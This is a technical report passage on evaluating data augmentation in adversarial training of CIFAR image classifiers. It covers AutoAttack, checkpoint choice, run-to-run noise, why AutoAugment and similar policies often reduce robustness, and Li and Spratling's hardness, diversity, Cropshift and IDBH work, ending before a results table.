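Croce and Hein proposed another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

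$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

$z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 if all the logits are ten times larger. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit.

### What AutoAttack runs

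AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adapts its step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. At set points, it halves the step and resumes from the best perturbation so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
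|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | Pushes towards one chosen wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class.

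Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them it was more than 10 points lower. Robust accuracy for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.4%. APGD on cross-entropy accounted for 1 point of that drop, and targeted APGD on DLR accounted for nearly all the rest.

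PGD overstates robust accuracy more for some models than for others, so comparisons between policies can be unreliable. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), ending the attack early on some training images hardly changed robust accuracy under PGD-10 (53.6% to 53.2%) but lowered it from 48.5% to 46.0% under AutoAttack. The two attacks can even rank models in opposite orders. When Tack and colleagues added one variant of their extra loss term to TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.6% under PGD-100 but fell from 46.3% to 43.3% under AutoAttack. They suspect the cause was that model's unusually low confidence.

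AutoAttack is slow because an image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries. Researchers therefore often use fewer images or a weaker version of the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test set, 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB, and acknowledges that some borderline images are then counted as robust. Smaller samples add noise. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 points on 10,000 images, 1 point on 2,500 and 1.6 points on 1,024. Testing every policy on the same images removes part of this noise from the comparison.

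AutoAttack still underlies RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that it tests only one perturbation limit and does not show how close it comes to the worst case. For perturbations bounded as in this report, their own combinations of attacks matched or beat it on 10 of 13 models not used in the design, but the margins were small. On a scale where 100 is the strongest result from their whole pool of attacks, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7 on those models, and their largest combination scored between 99.1 and 99.9. AutoAttack therefore remains adequate for comparing augmentation policies.

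### Best and last checkpoint

Because of robust overfitting, measured robust accuracy depends on the choice of checkpoint as well as the choice of attack. In Li and Spratling's baseline runs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.2% at the best checkpoint and 42.5% at the last.

When a policy is compared with the baseline at their last checkpoints, its measured gain includes the benefit of preventing a decline in robust accuracy that early stopping would also have prevented. Comparing their best checkpoints shows what the policy adds to early stopping. The most demanding test compares the policy's last checkpoint with the baseline's best, which shows whether augmentation can replace early stopping.

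Accidentally comparing a best checkpoint with a last one can be badly misleading. For the CIFAR-100 model of Rice and colleagues, Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 28.1%, which belongs to the best checkpoint, and an AutoAttack result of 19.0%. But APGD on cross-entropy alone gave 20.6%, close to the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. Croce and Hein therefore probably tested a late checkpoint, in which case most of the 9-point drop comes from robust overfitting rather than a stronger attack.

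The choice of checkpoint matters most when images are scarce. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 came before epoch 90 of 400 with the original images alone, and at the end of the run with 20 million generated images added.

### Choosing a checkpoint with few images

Tack and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by measuring PGD-10 accuracy on the test set after every epoch, as did Li and Spratling. Rice and colleagues object that this leaks information from the test set, because the highest of 200 noisy measurements tends to overstate accuracy. In their check with 1,000 held-out images, the bias was only 0.2 points, but that matters when the claimed gain is 0.5 points.

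Held-out images avoid the leak, but small datasets rarely have enough images to spare. Suppose that on 10% of images, one of two checkpoints is right and the other is wrong. With $n$ held-out images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, which is 1 point for 1,000 images and 3.2 points for 100. A 6-point decline will therefore show up reliably with 1,000 images but may not with 100.

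Holding out more images leaves fewer for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports that robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 55.8% to 54.6% as the held-out part of CIFAR-10 grew from 1,000 to 8,000 images. That method also uses the held-out images to adjust the weights, so accuracy might drop more when they are used only for validation.

One option is to choose the stopping epoch on a temporary split, then retrain on all the images for the same number of weight updates. Another is to fix a short schedule in advance. The original TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, before much overfitting can occur. But a short schedule may disadvantage strong augmentation, because heavily altered images can take longer to learn.

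The third option is a policy that hardly overfits. Tack and colleagues point out that a tenth of CIFAR-10 leaves too few images for a validation set, which makes a training method that needs no early stopping more valuable. Without a validation set, a gain at the last checkpoint is useful even if stopping at the right time would have achieved the same.

### One change of policy, measured five ways

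The AutoAugment experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much these choices matter. The figures below are robust accuracy in per cent. The PGD-100 figures are from Tack and colleagues, and the AutoAttack figures are from Li and Spratling, averaged over three runs. Both groups trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Checkpoints compared | Base augmentation | AutoAugment | Gain |
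|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | Last with last | 44.86 | 55.18 | 10.32 |
| PGD-100 | Baseline's best with AutoAugment's last | 52.67 | 55.18 | 2.51 |
| AutoAttack | Last with last | 42.46 | 48.71 | 6.25 |
| AutoAttack | Best with best | 48.21 | 49.15 | 0.94 |
| AutoAttack | Baseline's best with AutoAugment's last | 48.21 | 48.71 | 0.50 |

Even under PGD, early stopping of the baseline removes about three quarters of the 10-point gain, leaving 2.5 points. Under AutoAttack, the remaining gain is only 0.5 points. The searched operations also account for only part of the 10-point gain. When Tack and colleagues added Cutout to base augmentation, the model reached 49.95% under PGD-100, so Cutout supplied about half of the gain.

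The 6-point gain at the last checkpoint is far larger than the noise. Li and Spratling report standard deviations of 0.23 points for the baseline and 0.22 for AutoAugment, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.2 points.

The smaller gains are less certain. At the best checkpoint, the standard deviations were 0.57 for the baseline and 0.38 for AutoAugment. The standard error of the 0.94-point gain is then

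$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57^2+0.38^2}{3}} \approx 0.40 .$$

With only three runs of each policy, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 2.1 points for the larger gain and about −0.7 to 1.7 points for the 0.50-point gain. Both intervals include zero, so AutoAugment may add nothing to an early-stopped baseline. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, about four runs of each policy would be enough to distinguish the larger gain from zero, and about eight would be enough for the smaller one.

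Results vary even more between laboratories. Over five seeds, Tack and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 40.71% under AutoAttack for the baseline's last checkpoint, 1.75 points below Li and Spratling's figure for nominally the same setting. The two groups used different implementations of AutoAttack, which may explain part of the gap. A policy therefore needs a baseline trained in the same codebase, not one copied from another paper.

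Two earlier papers, by Carmon and colleagues and by Gowal and colleagues, found AutoAugment worse than the early-stopped baseline. Li and Spratling suspect that "AutoAugment" referred to different procedures in different papers. Neither earlier paper makes clear whether its version included Cutout, and one doesn't make clear whether it included flips and crops. Network size may also have affected the results. With a true gain as small as half a point, either difference could make AutoAugment look worse than the baseline.

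### How PGD led to the wrong checkpoint

The attack used to select a checkpoint also affects the result. Li and Spratling selected checkpoints with PGD-10 and then tested them with AutoAttack. With AutoAugment on a narrow Wide-ResNet-34-1, the selected checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 42.6%, and the last checkpoint had 43.3%. Robust overfitting, measured as the selected checkpoint's accuracy minus the last checkpoint's, was therefore negative, because the selected checkpoint was not the best under AutoAttack.

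They then ran both attacks every ten epochs during training. Robust accuracy peaked at different epochs under the two attacks, so selecting by PGD-10 had picked a checkpoint that resisted PGD-10 unusually well but was more vulnerable to AutoAttack. The best-checkpoint figures for AutoAugment may therefore be somewhat too low. On the PreAct ResNet-18, the selected checkpoint beat the last one, but they may have missed an even better one.

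Running all of AutoAttack after every epoch would take too much compute. An alternative that needs less is to save a checkpoint every few epochs, shortlist several with PGD, and compare those and the last one under targeted APGD on held-out images. Targeted APGD suits this comparison because it came closest to the full AutoAttack result on most of the CIFAR models that Croce and Hein tested.

### A tuned baseline and equal compute

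Ordinary training settings can affect robust accuracy more than the augmentation policy does. Pang and colleagues found that these settings were highly inconsistent across more than twenty published methods. Changing the weight decay, which penalises large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate lowered robust accuracy under PGD-10 by almost 3 points. A small weight decay also made robust overfitting worse, so augmentation may look especially helpful when the baseline uses one.

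Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty and takes little extra compute. In the same study, adding it to the baseline raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 49.2%, nearly as much as AutoAugment did at the best checkpoint.

Augmentation policies should also be tuned carefully before they are compared. Li and Spratling tuned the strength of Cutout and CutMix for each network, but used AutoAugment's published settings because they lacked the computing resources to tune it. Their result is a fair test of AutoAugment as people usually use it, but may underestimate how well a tuned version would perform.

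Policies also need to be compared at equal compute. If a policy needs a longer run, the baseline should get the same number of weight updates and attack steps, with early stopping. A method that attacks two copies of each image does about twice the work per epoch, so its baseline should get twice as many epochs.

### Checklist

Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published a general checklist for such tests, and warned that a worthless defence could satisfy every item. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies that list item by item, including the advice to vary the perturbation limit and to test with attacks not used in training. For comparing augmentation policies, a shorter list covers the main risks:

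- Test with AutoAttack at a stated perturbation limit, on the same images for every policy.
- Fix the checkpoint rule before training. Report the best and last checkpoints of both models, and say which images and which attack selected the best one.
- Train at least three seeds per policy, and more if the expected gain is below one point. Report the standard deviation.
- Tune the baseline's weight decay, learning rate and stopping epoch as carefully as the policy's strength.
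- Give both models the same number of weight updates and attack steps.
- Suspect a false gain if it appears under PGD but not AutoAttack, or if it disappears against an early-stopped baseline.
- Suspect a faulty attack if Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks fail, or if accuracy stays above chance at a limit of 128/255, which lets the attacker turn any image plain grey.

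## Adding a standard policy without other changes

The easiest way to use AutoAugment in adversarial training is to apply it to the images before the attack, without changing the network, loss or training schedule. In five comparisons on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks, this lowered robust accuracy four times, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and raised it once, by 0.9 points.

All five comparisons used essentially the full training set, about 5,000 images per class, so they cannot establish whether a policy helps when images are scarce. They do help explain what can go wrong.

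### Results on the full CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tried AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix at their default settings on a Wide-ResNet-28-10. They used plain adversarial training and stopped each run early based on 1,024 held-out images. For the final test, they combined Auto-PGD with another targeted attack, MultiTargeted. On two published models, this combination gave results within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

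In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide-ResNet-34-10 with a version of TRADES and AWP that uses less compute, taking two attack steps instead of ten. The perturbation limit grows steadily from 0 to 8/255 during training. Their attack, GAMA, gave robust accuracies about 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did for both baselines.

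Li and Spratling tested their PreAct ResNet-18 alongside a Wide-ResNet-34-1, which is as deep as the Wide-ResNet-34-10 but a tenth as wide. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a combination without a result.

| | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Wide-ResNet-34-1 | PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plain | TRADES with AWP | TRADES with AWP | Plain | Plain |
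| Attack | Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted | GAMA | GAMA | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
| Checkpoint | Best | Last | Last | Best | Best |
| No augmentation | – | 43.20 | 47.98 | – | – |
| Base augmentation | 50.80 | 50.00 | 55.58 | 45.11 | 48.21 |
| AutoAugment | 50.37 | 48.11 | 53.99 | 42.62 | 49.15 |
| RandAugment | 47.37 | 44.66 | – | – | – |
| TrivialAugment | – | – | – | 42.06 | 48.83 |
| AugMix | 50.12 | 48.84 | – | – | – |
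| Cutout | – | 50.14 | – | 45.22 | 49.18 |
| CutMix | – | 41.57 | – | 45.10 | 49.73 |
| MixUp | – | 45.07 | – | – | – |

Augmentation clearly helps in adversarial training. Flips and crops alone added about 7 points on the ResNet-18 and nearly 8 on the Wide-ResNet-34-10, but stronger policies cause problems.

AutoAugment's loss of 0.43 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments could be chance. They trained their baseline ten times, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the loss is less than two standard deviations, and they tested only the better of two models for each policy. AutoAugment's other losses are too large to be chance. On the ResNet-18, it lost 1.9 points, while three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. On the Wide-ResNet-34-1, it lost 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.2.

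RandAugment did much worse than AutoAugment in both studies that tested it, although the two perform almost equally in ordinary training. The implementation may be partly responsible. Rebuffi and colleagues chose a different implementation because, in the original code, even a low strength setting can produce severe versions of some operations, such as Posterize, which reduces the number of distinct colour levels.

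AutoAugment lowered accuracy mainly on attacked images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.2% on the Wide-ResNet-28-10 and from 82.5% to 83.4% on the PreAct ResNet-18, and it hardly changed on the two networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained. It dropped only on the narrow network, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Gowal and colleagues also repeated their tests with 500,000 extra images labeled by a classifier. The policies now caused larger drops: 1.8 points instead of 0.4 for AutoAugment, 5.9 instead of 3.4 for RandAugment, and 1.8 instead of 0.7 for AugMix. This would be expected if altered copies substitute for new images, since they would then help less when real images are plentiful. By the same reasoning, the drop should shrink on a small dataset and might become a gain. But the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and training length, and neither used fewer images than the full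 CIFAR-10.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the groups meant different things by "AutoAugment". Li and Spratling followed the original recipe, including a 16 × 16 Cutout, whereas Addepalli and colleagues apparently omitted Cutout. Gowal and colleagues may have replaced the default flips and crops with AutoAugment, RandAugment or AugMix, since their results list colour jitter as an addition to the default but list these policies by name alone. They also describe all three policies as mainly tuned for ImageNet, which leaves some doubt about which AutoAugment policy they used.

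Leaving out padding and cropping could easily turn a gain into a loss, which may be why one group reported opposite results for AutoAugment within a year. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with TRADES and weight averaging, and found that AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. In a revised paper later that year, they combined AutoAugment with padding and cropping. Robust accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 54.4% for padding and cropping alone. The same network reached 49.7% without any augmentation.

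Cutout may account for the one gain in the table. At the best checkpoint on the PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAugment with Cutout reached 49.15% and Cutout alone reached 49.18%, so the searched operations added nothing. At the last checkpoint, they added about one point (48.7% compared with 47.8%). The comparison slightly favours Cutout alone, because Li and Spratling had tuned the size of its square to 20 × 20.

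Network size has a large effect. Li and Spratling used the same code, loss and attack for both of their networks, but AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 points on the narrow network and raised it by 0.9 on the other. The narrow network also lost clean accuracy, which suggests that it could not fit the altered images. Some of the drop may come from the 16 × 16 Cutout, since the best square for this network was 8 × 8. A larger network does not guarantee a gain, however. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points on a Wide-ResNet-34-10 and by 1.9 on a ResNet-18.

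The training method helps to explain that result. AutoAugment reduces robust overfitting, so it helps more when the baseline overfits badly. The PreAct ResNet-18 baseline lost 5.7 points of robust accuracy after its peak, and AutoAugment raised its last-checkpoint robust accuracy by 6.3 points. The narrow network's baseline lost only 1.3 points, and AutoAugment lowered its last-checkpoint accuracy by 0.6. The two baselines trained with AWP lost nothing after their peak, so AutoAugment had no overfitting to prevent and only its harmful effects remained.

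Four networks from two laboratories are thin evidence for such a rule, but it suggests comparing the baseline's best and last checkpoints before adding a policy. If they are equally robust, the policy can help only by raising peak robustness, which is harder. A gain is still possible with TRADES, since Rebuffi and colleagues used it when they gained 1.2 points from AutoAugment. They also averaged the weights and trained for 400 epochs, twice as long as Gowal and colleagues, who had found a small drop on a network of the same size.

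The choice of attack explains little of the disagreement within the table, because all three groups used attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

### Do strong policies destroy low-level features?

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, the fine local details of an image such as edges and textures. They based this on a comparison of MixUp with Cutout and CutMix. MixUp worked best when each blend stayed close to one of its two originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which can cover almost 40% of a CIFAR-10 image, so large changes to an image were not harmful in themselves. The difference may be that blending disturbs detail across the whole image, while a patch leaves the detail on either side of its edges intact.

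This comparison depended on weight averaging, and the ranking can differ in simpler training. Addepalli and colleagues found CutMix worse than MixUp (41.6% against 45.1%), and both far below base augmentation. Their test put CutMix at a disadvantage because it takes longer to train. With a different activation function and several other improvements to the training recipe, their CutMix result rose to 47.7%, still below the 50.0% for base augmentation on their standard network.

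Preserving local detail is not enough without adversarial training either. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, found that CutMix and MixUp alone made ordinary networks more vulnerable than no augmentation, while a mix of flips, rotations and colour changes made them less vulnerable. Error under attack remained high in every case, even at a perturbation limit of 1/255.

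Testing one operation at a time gives more direct evidence. Rebuffi and colleagues restricted RandAugment to a single operation, trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 at strengths 3 and 5, and compared each operation with the median of all 15. Addepalli and colleagues tested four of the same operations on their ResNet-18, and their results can be compared with base augmentation. The figures are differences in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

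| Operation | Strength 3, relative to median | Strength 5, relative to median | ResNet-18, relative to base augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | −6.84 | −5.18 | – |
| Posterize | −0.59 | −4.20 | – |
| Solarize | −2.15 | +0.49 | – |
| Rotate | +0.20 | −0.39 | – |
| Equalize | +0.78 | +0.59 | – |
| Brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 | −3.58 |
| Contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 | −3.46 |
| Colour balance | +0.39 | +0.68 | −0.13 |
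| Sharpness | −0.39 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The other six operations were within 0.8 points of the median. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that Invert, Posterize and Solarize hurt robustness, and removed them from RandAugment. They tuned both versions over the same 12 settings, and the shortened policy reached 56.5% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 55.5% for the full one.

Much of the detail in the two middle columns is noise. Rebuffi and colleagues measured these differences on 1,024 held-out images, so each image is worth 0.1 points and differences of about a point mean little. Invert stands out at both strengths, and Posterize at the higher one. Solarize, which inverts only the brighter pixels, was 22 images below the median at strength 3 but 5 above it at strength 5, and a truly harmful operation should not do better at a higher strength.

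The low-level explanation fits Posterize well, because Posterize removes fine gradations of colour. It fits Invert less well, because a photographic negative keeps every edge and texture and only swaps light and dark. A simpler explanation for Invert is that the test set contains no negatives, so the network learns to handle images it is never tested on.

Changes to brightness and contrast were the most harmful of the four operations that Addepalli and colleagues tested, but they scored above the median in tests by Rebuffi and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the two groups applied them at different strengths. Dimming an image or lowering its contrast has the same effect as raising the perturbation limit, so a severe change can do much more harm than a mild one. Changing the colour balance can turn an image grey, but it preserves most of the contrast between light and dark, and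 it did almost no harm.

The colour-jitter tests of Gowal and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their augmentation always turned a fifth of the images grey, and they varied the strength of the other colour changes. Grey conversion alone gave a robust accuracy of 51.5%, 0.7 points above the baseline, even though removing colour greatly changes an image's low-level statistics. As the jitter grew to its full strength of 0.5, robust accuracy fell to 49.5%.

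Another result fits poorly with the idea that damaged low-level features are the main problem. Addepalli and colleagues removed the spatial operations (shearing, rotating and shifting) from AutoAugment and kept those that alter colours and brightness. Robust accuracy rose from 48.1% to 48.8%, and clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.7%. Both should have fallen if the idea were right, because the remaining operations were all of the kind that is supposed to do the harm. The spatial operations must also have been doing some harm.

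The term "low-level features" is also too vague to predict which operations will hurt. Addepalli and colleagues tried to measure changes in these features in two ways. The first, the difference between colour histograms, was more than twice as large for AutoAugment as for base augmentation (289 and 134). The second, the distance between each 8 × 8 patch and its closest match in the original image or its mirror image, was only slightly larger for AutoAugment (51 and 44, with standard deviations above 20). AutoAugment therefore changes an image's colours much more than its local structure. But a colour histogram changes just as much when an image turns grey harmlessly as when a loss of contrast makes it easier to attack.

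### Is the problem a shift between training and test images?

Addepalli and colleagues offer a different explanation: a strong policy makes the training images too unlike the test images. They treat the augmented images as a source distribution $s$ and the test images as a target distribution $t$, and apply a known bound on how well a classifier $f$ carries over from one to the other:

$$R_t(f) \;\le\; R_s(f) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(s,t) + \lambda$$

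$R_t(f)$ is the error on test images, and the three terms on the right limit how large it can be:

- $R_s(f)$ is the error on new images with the same augmentation. A varied policy lowers it by reducing overfitting, but a policy that makes images hard to recognise raises it.
- $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(s,t)$ measures the shift. Any two classifiers from the family $\mathcal F$ disagree on some share of the augmented images and some share of the test images. This term is the largest difference between those two shares that any pair can produce.
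- $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $R_s + R_t$ that a single classifier in the family can reach. A larger network can reach a lower value.

Addepalli and colleagues argue that adversarial training worsens both the shift between training and test images and the shortage of capacity. The network needs more capacity because it has to classify each image correctly and keep the same prediction when the image is slightly perturbed. Because an attack works on pixels, it finds different perturbations for an image whose pixels AutoAugment has changed. Attacked training images could therefore differ from attacked test images more than clean training images differ from clean test images.

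To check this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A larger FID means the sets are less alike. Each number below is the FID between augmented and unaugmented images.

| Augmentation | Clean images | Attacked images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base augmentation | 24.02 | 33.41 | 9.39 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 | 6.13 |

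FID is largest for attacked AutoAugment images, as Addepalli and colleagues expected. But the attack raised FID more for base augmentation than for AutoAugment, narrowing the gap between the two policies from 13.6 on clean images to 10.3 on attacked ones. By this measure, the extra shift cannot explain why a policy that helps ordinary training hurts adversarial training. However, FID is only a rough stand-in for the distance in the bound, which depends on what the classifiers can distinguish.

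Their robust accuracy figures, given in per cent, raise another difficulty. They tested each network on attacked versions of both ordinary test images and test images altered by AutoAugment.

| Network | Training augmentation | Ordinary test images | AutoAugment test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Base | 50.00 | 37.07 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 48.11 | 43.22 |
| ResNet-18 | Half of each | 50.01 | 40.93 |
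| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Base | 55.58 | 40.83 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | AutoAugment | 53.99 | 48.98 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Half of each | 54.15 | 45.56 |

After training with AutoAugment, the ResNet-18 had an error of 56.8% on AutoAugment images and only 51.9% on ordinary ones, which it had not trained on. The bound would therefore hold even if the shift and $\lambda$ were both zero, and the same is true for the wide network. An upper bound also cannot show that accuracy has to fall, since the true error may be far below it. These figures mainly show how hard the altered images are, which is reflected in $R_s$.

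Training the ResNet-18 with AutoAugment raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points on altered images but still lowered it by 1.9 points on ordinary ones. Learning to classify the altered images seems to have reduced accuracy on the ordinary ones. If a lack of capacity caused this loss, the wide network should have avoided most of it, but it still lost 1.6 points on ordinary images.

Giving half of each batch base augmentation and the other half AutoAugment should ease such a conflict. This removed all of the loss on the ResNet-18 but recovered only 0.2 of the 1.6 points on the wide network, even though the wide network had more capacity for learning both kinds of image. Neither the shift nor the capacity explanation given by Addepalli and colleagues predicts this pattern. Mixing batches takes little extra compute and can limit the damage from a policy, but it did not improve on base augmentation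 on either network.

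## Setting the strength and variety of augmentation

Standard policies such as AutoAugment use strengths that suit clean accuracy in ordinary training. Li and Spratling looked for settings that suit adversarial training and found that two properties matter. Hardness is how much an augmentation lowers the robust accuracy of a reference model, and diversity is how varied the augmented images are. Increasing diversity usually helped, but increasing hardness helped only up to a point, which was much lower for a small network than for a larger one.

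### How to measure hardness

Li and Spratling adversarially trained a reference model $M$ without augmentation. They attacked it with PGD-50 on the ordinary test images $D$ and on an augmented version of them, $D'$. Hardness is the ratio of the two robust accuracies:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on } D}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on } D'}$$

The reference model had a robust accuracy of 46.93% on the ordinary images. An augmentation that lowers this to 30% has a hardness of 46.93/30 = 1.56, and one that leaves it unchanged has a hardness of 1.

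The ratio puts different operations on a common scale. Li and Spratling defined seven levels of hardness and looked for the strength at which each operation matched each level. Three of the levels are shown below.

| Level | Robust accuracy on augmented images | Hardness | Rotation | Contrast | Cutout square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.04 | 3° | 92% of original | 3 × 3 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.56 | 15° | 67% | 11 × 11 |
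| 7 | 15% | 3.12 | 31° | 50% | 18 × 18 |

Halving the contrast cut the model's robust accuracy by about two thirds, which fits the earlier argument that halving contrast acts like doubling the perturbation limit.

The reference model requires one adversarial training run. After that, testing each candidate setting requires only an attack on augmented images, so discarding extreme settings before training with them takes little additional compute.

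### What happens as hardness rises

Li and Spratling trained a Wide-ResNet-34-1 on CIFAR-10 with one of 12 transformations at a time, each with a 50% chance of altering an image. Ten had seven levels of hardness, while colour balance and sharpness had three. To keep diversity low, Cutout blanked the same square throughout a run, and Cropshift, a cropping variant described below, always made the same crop.

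Robust overfitting became milder as hardness rose. Accuracy at the last checkpoint went through roughly three phases:

- At low hardness, clean and robust accuracy both rose. Only some transformations showed this phase, such as Cropshift at levels 1 and 2.
- At higher hardness, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising.
- At the highest hardness, both fell, although robust overfitting continued to shrink.

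Li and Spratling attribute this to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity benefits from more complex data. Once that capacity is used up, it fits the images less well and clean accuracy falls. Robust accuracy can still rise for a while because the network overfits less, until the poorer fit outweighs that benefit.

The evidence for the third phase comes from whole policies rather than single transformations. On the same narrow network, base augmentation gave 79.0% clean accuracy and 43.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint. Adding an 8 × 8 Cutout gave 78.4% and 44.4%, and the gain in robust accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. TrivialAugment gave 73.4% and 41.9%, and both drops are much larger than the variation between runs.

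On a PreAct ResNet-18, which has about 24 times as many weights as the smaller network, TrivialAugment lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.3% but raised robust accuracy from 42.5% to 48.6%. The same policy was therefore too hard for the smaller network but useful for the larger one. The best Cutout square was also larger for the larger network, at 20 × 20 pixels instead of 8 × 8, so anyone who changes the network has to tune the strength again.

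Colour balance and the horizontal and vertical shifts were exceptions to the pattern. They helped at other levels, but at level 3, training with any of them gave about the same robust overfitting and final robust accuracy as training without augmentation. Colour balance at level 3 makes every picture nearly grey, which may reduce variety. Li and Spratling point out that the object usually sits in the centre of a CIFAR-10 image, so a larger shift mostly replaces more background with black. This explains why stronger shifts made little difference, but not the sudden loss of benefit at level 3.

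Li and Spratling attribute these exceptions to a defect in their measure. The ratio reflects how vulnerable a model is on altered images it never trained on, which can differ from how hard those images are to learn. The single-transformation results were also measured with PGD-50, which can overstate robust accuracy. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact level at which each phase begins.

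### Three kinds of diversity

Type diversity is the number of different transformations in use. Li and Spratling built pools of up to ten transformations of similar hardness and applied one at random to each image. Larger pools reduced robust overfitting and raised clean and robust accuracy, especially when the transformations were harder.

Spatial diversity is the number of places where a transformation can act. A 4 × 4 square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 841 positions, whereas a rotation by a given angle has only two versions, clockwise and anticlockwise. When Cutout and Cropshift could act at a new position each time, robust overfitting fell sharply and both accuracies rose at nearly every level of hardness.

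Strength diversity is how widely the augmentation strength varies around a fixed average. Li and Spratling compared a constant strength of 4 with strengths drawn at random from 3 to 5, 2 to 6 and 1 to 7. Wider ranges raised clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but they clearly improved robust accuracy only for Cutout, Cropshift and rotation.

If a policy needs to be harder, stronger cropping is a better choice than stronger colour changes because it also adds many new positions.

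### Cropshift and the IDBH policy

With base augmentation, the amount of picture lost to cropping varies from nothing to four rows and four columns, so the padding size does not fix the hardness. Cropshift controls the loss directly:

1. Choose a strength $N$, the total number of rows and columns to remove, and split it at random between the two.
2. Cut a region of the remaining size from a random place in the image.
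3. Paste it at a random place on a black image of the original size.

With $N = 8$, the program might remove 3 columns and 5 rows, which leaves a region 29 pixels wide and 27 high. There are 24 places to cut such a region from and 24 places to paste it.

Li and Spratling built Cropshift into a policy called IDBH, for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness". It has four layers. For the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they work as follows:

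1. **Flip.** Mirror the image with probability 0.5.
2. **Crop.** With probability 10/11, apply Cropshift at a strength between 1 and 10.
3. **Colour or shape.** Apply one of nine operations at a random strength. Three times in four, this changes the colour, brightness, contrast or sharpness. Otherwise it rotates the image by up to 10° or shears it slightly.
4. **Erasing.** Blank a rectangle of random shape and position that covers 2% to 33% of the image. The weak version of the policy does this to half the images and the strong version to all of them.

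Li and Spratling tuned the layers together because changing one affects how hard the others can be. They allowed eight ranges for Cropshift, two versions of the colour and shape layer, and five settings for erasing, for a total of 80 combinations. The best combination for the narrow network used Cropshift only up to strength 5 and no erasing. The best for SVHN used larger rotations and shears, erased up to half of every image, and left out flips, which are unsuitable for digits.

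The table gives results for IDBH and the baseline in per cent. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint. Li and Spratling used AutoAttack on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet, where they could run only a 50-step Auto-PGD attack with five restarts.

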